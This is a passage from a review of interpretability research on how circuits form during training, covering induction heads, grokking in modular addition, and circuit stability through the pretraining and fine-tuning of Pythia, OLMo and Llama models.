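In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer model on random tokens in which one passage was repeated, and the circuit formed suddenly. It is puzzling that training finds this circuit at all, because the preceding token alone does not help predict the next one in such text. A previous-token head is therefore useless without an induction head, and an induction head has nothing to match without a previous-token head.

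Their preferred explanation, which they present as speculation, is that a new network already contains faint versions of many circuits. A head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the preceding token, which makes a rough induction head slightly useful. As either head improves, the gradient on the other grows, so learning speeds up.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the effect with a toy model in which three parts only work as a product. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

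L = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent pushes a upwards with a strength of (1 − abc) · bc. If all three parts are at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is about 0.22. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops quickly. If b and c are fixed at 1 from the start, the push on a is 1 − a, which is 0.9 when a is 0.1 and then shrinks steadily. The plateau disappears, and a approaches its final value along a smooth exponential curve.

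This suggests a way to find the parts of a real circuit. The researchers clamp a computation, forcing it to its ideal value at every training step while the rest of the network learns. If the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, at least two of the remaining computations depend on each other. If the loss falls smoothly, only one is left.

Singh and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks as it learned to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with a label for each, then another example of one of them for the model to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to take the answer from the context. Its accuracy first settled at 50%, when it was choosing between the two labels shown, then jumped to 99.99%. For the clamping experiments, they kept only one head in the second layer.

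| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
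| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The circuit therefore depends on three parts: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label. Researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy. Many checkpoint studies use attention to the previous token as a sign of progress, but this may be misleading, because giving the model perfect attention of this kind made little difference (second row of the table).

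The three parts also explain why some data delay the circuit's formation. Having more classes of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while having more labels greatly slowed the learning of copying but not matching.

The full model, with eight heads in the second layer, formed several induction heads, although one would have been enough. The model reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest head active in that layer, and also about 98% with only that head turned off. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference. A researcher who tested heads only by removing them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that most of them had no part in the task. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with a single second-layer head from the start, it learned the task whichever of the eight they kept, though somewhat later. The extra heads made learning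 faster but also make the behaviour harder to remove.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues fully reverse-engineered a different circuit. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which becomes 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The model soon got every training pair right but nearly all the unseen pairs wrong. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

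The finished model adds by rotation. It treats each number as an angle, using a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
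3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The model adds up the results for its different frequencies to get the logit of c.

A cosine has its maximum value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. With a = 50, b = 80 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is w · 113 = 2πk, or k full turns. The model doesn't have to check whether the sum has passed 113, because subtracting 113 changes the angle by k full turns and leaves the cosine the same.

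The model in the main experiment used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table compares the right answer with two wrong ones, giving all five frequencies equal weight, which the real model does only roughly:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
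| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

A single frequency doesn't separate the answers clearly. At k = 14, the score for 25 is 0.998, almost the same as for 17. The other frequencies lower the score for 25.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the model's logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons follow a simple formula that uses a single frequency. To test whether the computation is localised to the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues compared the effects of removing different frequencies from the logits. Removing any key frequency raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

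### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The researchers knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it at earlier checkpoints, using two measures. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the parts of the logits at the key frequencies remain, which shows how well the rotation circuit would do without interference. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those parts are removed, which shows how well the model could do by memorising alone.

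| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the model's performance barely changes on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. But the rising excluded loss means it depends less and less on what it memorised, even for pairs it has seen thousands of times. Test performance jumps only in the third phase, after the rotation circuit has formed.

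The likely driver is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using a general rule, so weight decay favours the rule once the model has learned it. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the model never generalised and its excluded loss did not rise.

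The same three phases appeared in four more runs from different random starts. All five models finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but their circuits formed at different times and used different frequencies.

### Why progress can stay hidden

While the model still holds its memorised answers, they interfere with the general rule. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, describes the effect as noise. On a pair the model has never seen, the memorising weights still add meaningless values to the logits.

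Suppose the rotation circuit puts the right answer 4 logits ahead of every other, and the memorising weights add a random amount between 0 and 6 to each of the 112 wrong answers. At least one wrong answer will almost always score higher than the right one, so accuracy is close to zero. If the random amounts shrink to between 0 and 3, the right answer always scores highest. Accuracy can therefore go from near zero to 100% while the circuit and the random amounts change gradually.

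The induction circuit's long plateau has a different cause, because its parts do little until all of them are partly in place. A measure of one part, such as how well queries match keys, can improve before the whole circuit has much effect on the output.

The choice of measure can also exaggerate a jump. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, the whole answer is right 59% of the time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a dispute over whether this effect mostly explains the sudden abilities of large models. Some researchers hold that it does, while others still find sharp jumps with continuous measures such as the loss. In the small models discussed here, the loss also drops suddenly, so the choice of measure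 can't be the whole explanation.

An average loss can hide sudden improvements. When Nanda and colleagues trained a model on ordinary five-digit addition, it learned each digit of the answer in a separate jump. The overall loss showed only small bumps, and one jump was not visible because it overlapped with another.

These measures do not forecast the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. Calculating restricted loss, for example, requires knowing the five key frequencies, which nobody could have identified before the circuit existed. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to tell from a partly formed circuit when the jump will come.

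### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar order of events in a real language model and then interfered with it. They trained BERT, a 12-layer model that learns by filling in hidden words in text. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it by how often the attention pattern correctly links a word to the word it depends on.

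The structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The model improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only after that. But this sequence could be a coincidence. Across training runs with different random starts, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the model's abilities.

To test for a causal role, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

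total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the sum uses the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. Suppressing it throughout training prevented the sudden gain in grammatical ability, and the model stayed worse overall. Rewarding it throughout made the model improve faster at first but end up worse than one trained normally.

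The first result supports the claim that the model needs this structure to learn grammar. But besides keeping certain heads from specialising, the penalty makes it harder for any head to move information between related words, which would probably damage grammar however the model had learned it. Penalising attention between an equal number of unrelated word pairs would help separate the two explanations.

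Suppression also made the loss drop early, at around 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model had found another useful strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out. Chen and colleagues then suppressed the attention for only the first 3,000 steps. This model did better than the normal one even well after both had acquired the structure and the grammatical ability, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppression that continued past the early drop did lasting damage. Suppression can therefore help or harm depending on when it ends, and ablating the finished model could not have shown this.

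### Circuits that compete and share parts

Grokking can also be understood as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Vikrant Varma and colleagues with the explanation that the two differ in efficiency, meaning how large the weights must be to reach a given loss. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, whereas a generalising circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are. With enough data, the generalising circuit becomes more efficient.

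The experiments of Nanda and colleagues fit this account. Their model generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, memorised first and generalised later with 30–50%, and had not generalised after 40,000 epochs with 10% or 20%. Varma and colleagues also predicted and confirmed two effects. A network that has generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on a much smaller dataset, which they call ungrokking. A network should generalise only partly if its dataset is near the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, which they call semi-grokking.

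Other circuits share parts while they compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) again uses the two-layer model and the handwritten characters, to study why in-context learning sometimes fades during long training. This time, each character kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included an example of the character the model had to label, so the model could either copy the label from the context or remember it.

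To see whether the model was learning from the context or relying on memory, the researchers swapped the labels in the context. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. In the test, X appears with 25 and Y with 24, and the model then has to label X. It answers 25 if it learns from the context and 24 if it relies on memory. Early in training, the model followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it shifted towards the remembered label, and in the end it gave that label consistently.

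The final strategy combined memorization with copying. The model stored which label belonged to a character but could use it only if the label also appeared somewhere in the context. Accuracy was 98.7% when the label was present, even beside the wrong character, and barely above chance when it was missing. The second-layer heads found the stored label in the context and copied it to the output.

Singh and colleagues located the change by combining weights from different checkpoints. Replacing the second layer of an earlier checkpoint with the one from the end of training did not change the model's behaviour, provided the induction heads had already formed. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, behaviour no longer changed over training. So the switch took place in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began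 to attend to the current token. The former induction heads in the second layer stayed as they were and became part of the new strategy.

The two strategies also helped each other. In this model, in-context learning emerged quickly only while the slower hybrid strategy was also developing, since both needed the second layer to copy labels. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". When they changed the data so that the context contained the exact image used in the question, the hybrid strategy lost its advantage and in-context learning lasted.

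Tracking the circuit by listing its second-layer heads would have missed the change in algorithm, because the list would have stayed the same. Editing the model by ablating those heads to remove one strategy would also have damaged the other, because both depend on them.

A circuit can also form in more than one jump. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) links in-context meta-learning, where a model has to infer the task from examples in the prompt, to circuits that emerge in several phases.

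### From small models to large ones

The memorisation and cleanup phases depend on repeating the same examples many times, whereas language models see much of their training text only a few times in pretraining. The addition model saw the same 3,800 or so pairs up to 40,000 times. When Nanda and colleagues gave small models fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together and no grokking occurred. Circuits still formed suddenly, so sudden formation is more likely than grokking to carry over to language models.

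Transformers can learn different algorithms even for a task as simple as modular addition. Nearly all the generalising models that Nanda and colleagues examined used some version of the rotation algorithm, but *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites later work in which transformers learned one of two algorithms, Clock or Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle but compute the answer differently. A researcher who finds a circuit in one small model therefore can't assume that a larger model, or even the same model trained again, solves the task in the same way.

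The measures are also hard to apply to other tasks and larger models. Restricted and excluded loss rely on the mathematics of waves, which suits addition on a circle and few other tasks, and deriving them took a great deal of manual work. Clamping requires the researcher to know the ideal value of each computation, which nobody knows for most behaviours of a large model.

Large models can also contain circuits that don't fit in small ones. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences, as induction heads do, and also matched words across English, French and German. They think this suggests that induction heads could support more abstract kinds of in-context learning. But they note that in models above some size, other combinations of heads might form in the same window of training and together contribute more to the jump than induction heads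 do.

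## Do circuits stay the same during the pretraining of a language model?

In the language models tracked so far, the heads and neurons behind a behaviour often keep changing long after the behaviour has levelled off. The steps of the computation may be more stable, but the best evidence for this comes from a single task, IOI. The difference between stable components and stable steps matters for editing because an edit acts on particular components. If a head copies names early in training and later stops, disabling it in the finished model may do little, even if the model still solves IOI by the same steps.

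Few models can be studied this way, because most developers publish only the final weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding matrix develops, compares the publicly released sets of checkpoints. Pythia has the most closely spaced early checkpoints, and all its model sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. OLMo-2 also has usable early checkpoints, but Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000. SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, and most of the circuits discussed here form well before that point.

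### When the circuits appear

Tigges and colleagues carried out the first broad study of circuits through pretraining. They followed Pythia models across 300 billion training tokens, searching for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measuring behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. They used four tasks: IOI, completing a date with a later year, subject–verb agreement, and continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" rather than "she".

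All but the smallest model ended up at about the same level on these tasks, and once a model had learned a task, it rarely got much worse at it. Larger models did not always learn sooner. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model.

The time at which attention heads form may explain this limit. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models could pick a later year immediately afterward. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model began to solve IOI or just before. If a model needs name movers for IOI, and they form at about the same point whatever the model's size, extra parameters won't make it learn the task earlier.

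Like the evidence from the jump in in-context learning, this evidence rests on events happening at the same time. The checkpoints are also rather far apart. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, which leaves only about four checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so a difference of less than 2 billion tokens between two model sizes could go unnoticed. The shared timing may also come from the data, since all sizes are trained on the same text in the same order.

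Results from other model families suggest that the timing varies. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. The test used random tokens in which a pair AB occurred once and A then appeared again. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Pythia's circuit formed within the first 2.1% of training, or about 6 billion tokens, while OLMo 1B's formed at about 23 billion. OLMoE already had one at 20 billion tokens, its earliest public checkpoint. In all three models, the circuit formed early as a share of training, but the number of tokens differed. These figures are approximate because the study used only ten checkpoints per model.

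### Heads that change jobs

Tigges and colleagues tracked individual heads in Pythia-160m. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped behaving like one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 9 in layer 5, the main successor head, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks held up throughout.

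Other heads therefore seem to take over when one changes function. The researchers think self-repair could contribute but did not establish the mechanism. The observations also fit the reverse order, in which the new head becomes useful first and makes the old one redundant. Ablating the old head shortly before it fades and checking whether the new one compensates immediately would help distinguish between these explanations.

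The set of nodes in a circuit changed less from one checkpoint to another in larger models, while it fluctuated sharply in the two smallest. Even so, the pronoun circuit changed considerably late in training. Circuits in larger models also had more nodes, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to several heads sharing a job that one or two heads do in a small model. Within a single model, circuit size could stay level or vary widely during training, and they found no clear pattern.

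Xu found similar turnover in the induction circuits of all three models. About two-thirds of the final circuit's heads were already in it when it first formed. But the early circuit also contained many heads that later dropped out, so its Jaccard similarity to the final circuit was only 0.29–0.33. For example, suppose the final circuit has nine heads and the early one has fifteen, with six in both. The early circuit then contains two-thirds of the final heads, but the two circuits share only 6 of 18 distinct heads, a similarity of 0.33.

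Some of this turnover comes from the test itself. Xu ablated groups of heads that no longer met the criterion. Many had turned into attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of the text regardless of its content, and these no longer mattered to induction. Others had turned into duplicate-token heads, and induction still depended on them because one of its steps is finding the earlier copy of a token. A list based only on attention patterns would therefore drop these duplicate-token heads from the circuit while they were still part of it.

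The growth of attention sinks illustrates how much can change after a circuit forms. In OLMo 1B, they made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion, long after the induction circuit had appeared. Xu's paper is a single-author preprint and covers only behaviour on random tokens, but its ablations address whether a head that stops passing a test has stopped contributing, a question that the study of Pythia-160m left open.

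### Whether the IOI algorithm persists

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm stays the same despite this turnover by measuring the share of each step that came from the expected types of head. They measured this at every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer, and the shares for the two earlier steps were generally above 50%. None of the shares shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function. For instance, Pythia-160m lost one of its name movers at 30 billion tokens, but the name movers and copy-suppression heads together still accounted for most of the direct effect.

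The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although Pythia-160m did not use duplicate-token heads and the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they make the model less likely to predict the name that has occurred twice. The same type of head can therefore have opposite effects on the same task in different models, so anyone who chooses heads to ablate by their type would need to check what those heads do in the model at hand.

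This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but a share of 50% leaves half the influence on a step unexplained. The result also covers only one task in one model family. All four tasks are simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends.

### The neurons behind agreement

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) returned to subject–verb agreement in Pythia and looked inside the MLP blocks. They studied Pythia-1b and ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, so they could see whether a change was peculiar to one run. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after paired phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and a pair counted as correct only if the model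 got both right.

At step 512, the models still preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 91.7% at the end, so their behaviour stayed fairly constant over that period and, if anything, got slightly worse. Pythia-1b's errors at the end were on sentences in which the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject.

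The researchers then ranked all neurons at the subject's position with RelP and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. For necessity, they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. For sufficiency, they used

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

Here G is the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong verb, and G_other is the same difference when the subject is switched between singular and plural. G_swapped is the difference on the original sentence when only the chosen neurons take their values from the sentence with the switched subject. If G is 3.5 and G_other is −3.5, the chosen neurons are 50% sufficient when swapping their values lowers the difference to 0.

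Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons. It needed about 42 of them to reach the threshold at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000, and 41 at step 50,000. These counts are interpolated estimates, since the researchers tested only set sizes that are powers of two. But the circuit kept a stable core. Of the 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000, all were in the earlier set, 20 were in the set at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final one. Most of the smaller models also had a stable core, and their circuits tended to shrink until about halfway through training.

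The connections were less stable than the neurons. Early in Pythia-1b's training, two attention heads carried most of the information about grammatical number from the subject to the verb, and later a different head did. Some neurons mattered throughout training but changed which head they fed. Yao and colleagues tested this by altering a neuron at one position and measuring the effect on the answer, then repeating the change while holding one head's input from that position fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head.

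By the end of training, 18 neurons and one head captured most of the agreement signal, including in sentences with relative clauses and in ordinary Wikipedia text. This late circuit is much easier to edit than the early one. But a researcher who located the two heads that transported the signal at an early checkpoint would have picked the wrong heads for the finished model, even though accuracy hardly changed between that checkpoint and the end of training.

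### Facts in OLMo-7B

A model keeps learning new facts long after it has learned agreement. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked factual knowledge in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. It used 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the final model after about 2.7 trillion. The 160 facts, in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", covered ten relations. Seven were mostly about places, and three had people's names as answers, such as the author of a book.

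The model first reached 80% accuracy on the facts about places at about 104 billion tokens, but took until about 293 billion to reach it on names. Before then, the right name was often among its top ten candidates, but the model had yet to learn to rank it first. The researchers think names are harder because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places.

Patching every component at 40 checkpoints of a model this size would have taken too much compute. Hakimi and colleagues instead used information flow routes, a method that starts at the predicted token and works backwards, keeping only the components whose contribution to the next step exceeds a threshold. The method needs no corrupted prompts, but it measures what a component adds to the sum without intervening, so it cannot show that removing the component would change the answer.

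They gave each head a role according to how widely it appeared in these routes. General heads contributed to tokens throughout the sentences. Relation heads contributed mainly to the answers for one relation, such as capital cities, and fact heads contributed only to the answers for individual facts. A small fourth class of heads dealt with subjects and answers in general.

| Role of the head | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads late in training | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint |
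|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Any active role | 113 | 423 | – |

The model thus relied on general heads at first and added specialised ones later. General heads were also the most stable. When a fact head changed role, it most often became inactive or began to handle a whole relation. Role changes were most common in the early and late layers.

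The definitions probably make the turnover among fact heads look larger than it is. A relation has only 12 to 20 facts, and a head counts as a relation head once it contributes to more than 10% of the answers, so one or two additional facts can turn a fact head into a relation head. A small drop in a head's contribution can also take it below the threshold for being active. The similarity between the fact heads in the final model and those at the previous checkpoint was only 0.2, but the two are 1.9 trillion tokens apart.

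The MLP blocks appeared much more stable. Most of them stayed general, although many took on a relation role around when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that they used a much higher threshold for MLP blocks (0.9, compared with 0.1 for heads) and that a large unit is more likely to look general. The agreement neurons in Pythia illustrate the second problem, since a block can stay in the circuit while the number of its neurons that contribute to the task doubles or halves.

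Growth in the number of active heads also doesn't show that existing circuits were reorganised. The model did not yet know many of the facts at 20 billion tokens, so some of the later heads may have become active because there was more to recall. Researchers could separate the two effects by following only the facts that the model already recalls correctly at an early checkpoint.

### Less sharing between prompts in OLMo-2-1B

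According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the reuse of components across prompts in OLMo-2-1B fell from its early peak of 44–67%, mostly between 76 and 399 billion training tokens. For the rest of the main training run, reuse was 19–26% on IOI, 7–19% on addition and at most 15% on the multiple-choice tasks. On true-or-false expressions, it fell to 0–7%, and at about 4 trillion tokens no node appeared in enough prompts to form a shared circuit.

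It is hard to tell how much the model relied on these circuits, because its accuracy on several tasks was so close to chance that an ablation could barely lower it. This remained true until a final stage of about 51 billion tokens, which used selected data and a falling learning rate. In that stage, accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions, and from 38% to 98% on questions about the colours of objects. Reuse on the colour questions also rose, to 30–33%.

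IOI is the clearest case. Ablating the shared IOI circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of nodes of the same size. The difference was 50–70% of the model's normal accuracy from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main run, but only 9–13% after the final stage, when reuse had fallen to 7%. Even then, the model may still have depended on particular components for IOI. The circuit includes only nodes shared by at least 95% of prompts, so it leaves out more of the nodes that matter for each prompt when those nodes vary more between prompts. The model may also have gained backup components. With only 272 nodes in total, even random ablations do considerable damage, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

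### Why stable algorithms and changing circuits can coexist

These studies reach different verdicts on stability largely because they measure different things:

| Study | Models | What it follows | Course during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 160M–2.8B | Share of each IOI step due to the expected types of head | Fairly steady |
| Xu | Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, about 1B active parameters | Which heads pass a test for induction | About a third overlap between early and final circuits |
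| Yao and colleagues | Pythia, 410M and 1B | Neurons and heads behind verb agreement | Stable core of neurons, changing heads |
| Hakimi and colleagues | OLMo-7B | How widely each head contributes to recalling facts | General heads stable, fact heads changeable |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | OLMo-2-1B | Nodes that different prompts share | High at first, then lower |

Suppose a model starts with one name mover that copies every name, and later has two that each copy half the names. The algorithm is the same, and name movers still produce all of the answer. But the list of heads has changed, and each prompt's circuit now contains only one of the two. Neither head appears in the circuits of at least 95% of prompts, so both are left out of the shared set and reuse falls.

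The decline in reuse in OLMo-2-1B could be a sign of specialisation, since the growth of specialised heads in OLMo-7B would reduce reuse. The link is only plausible, because the two studies used different models, tasks and search methods. Measuring reuse and the steps of the IOI algorithm at the same checkpoints of one model would test it.

There is a similar explanation for why the agreement circuit shrank while the number of active heads in OLMo-7B almost quadrupled. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons needed for half of one grammatical behaviour that the model had already learned. Hakimi and colleagues counted every head that contributed to any of 160 facts, including facts the model had not yet learned.

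A model can change how it solves problems even while its performance stays steady. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that two families of models with up to 70 billion parameters, OLMo3 and Apertus, moved back and forth during pretraining between competing behaviours, such as repeating a memorised pattern and learning from the examples in the prompt, while Apertus's scores on common datasets stayed stable. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. These observations of behaviour don't identify the circuits involved, but they make it risky to assume that the stable IOI algorithm is typical. When several strategies work for a task, how much a model relies on each may keep changing until late in pretraining.

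## What does further training do to circuits that already exist?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model before releasing it, so that it follows instructions or solves particular kinds of problems, and users often fine-tune it again. Some researchers find that fine-tuning mostly strengthens the circuit a model already has, while others find that it changes the connections between components. This matters for editing because a circuit found in a base model may differ from the one in a model fine-tuned from it.

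### Keeping track of boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which properties belong to which thing in a text. The prompts described the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The descriptions name each object before its box, but the unfinished sentence names the box first, so the model can't find a matching phrase and continue it. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

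The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from it. In each test, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and left the MLP blocks unchanged.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 0% |
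| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The old circuit reproduced 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. In the two arithmetic models, it was more accurate than the full Llama-7B. The random circuits had as many heads at each token position as the old circuit, but they are a weak baseline because averaging out most of a model's heads would disable almost any behaviour.

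The circuit was also no longer complete. Fresh searches of Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. Ablating the Llama-7B circuit to disable entity tracking in these models would therefore leave about 100 contributing heads in place.

The circuit finds the right object by its position. At the first mention of the queried box, one group of heads gathers information about that part of the text. At the box's label in the question, a second group detects the position of the right object. A third group carries this position to the last token, where the value fetchers use it in their queries to attend to the object and copy it into the output.

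Prakash and colleagues tested this account by patching in activations from a prompt about different boxes and objects. If the answer in that prompt is the third object, patching the position heads should make the model name the third object in the original prompt. Patching the second and third groups had this effect, and each group kept its role in the fine-tuned models.

The researchers then used cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. They ran the same prompt through two models and replaced activations in Llama-7B with those from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B. Replacing the output of the value fetchers was enough to raise Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. Replacing the output of the heads that carry the position also helped substantially. Llama-7B could use these activations without any adjustment, so the models must still represent the information in a similar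 way.

The value fetchers themselves may not have improved. They come last in the circuit, so their output already reflects any improvement in the earlier steps. The gain from the position heads suggests that part of the improvement arises there. Transplanting the value fetchers' weights instead of their outputs would distinguish improvement in these heads from improvement in their inputs, because the new heads would have to work with Llama-7B's own inputs.

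### Stronger heads, damaged heads and wrappers

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on IOI, the task they were studying, and repeated the circuit search after different numbers of epochs. The average logit difference rose from 3.56 to 11.56 after 3 epochs and 26.83 after 100, but they found no new mechanism. The existing heads had stronger effects, and additional heads took on the same roles. One backup name mover became a regular name mover. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they work against the right answer.

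Running the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model shows how much the additional heads contributed. After 3 epochs, the original heads produced a logit difference 2.2 below the new circuit's 11.50, a gap of 19%. After 100 epochs, the gap was 0.41 out of 26.65, or less than 2%. The circuit kept gaining heads, but the original ones produced nearly all of the final effect. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the existing circuit, although the model could already do the task, so training put little pressure on it to develop another method.

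Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on corrupted data, in which a random name from outside the sentence replaced the right answer. After 3 epochs, "Mary" still had the highest logit in a John-and-Mary sentence, at 21.70, but "Elizabeth", which was not in the sentence, had 21.40. Mary was therefore only about 1.35 times as probable as Elizabeth. The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the researchers found no separate mechanism that suppressed it. Retraining on correct data restored the original mechanism within a few epochs.

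They conclude that the damage is localised to the circuit. However, they concentrated on the attention heads of the original circuit, which made them more likely to find the damage there.

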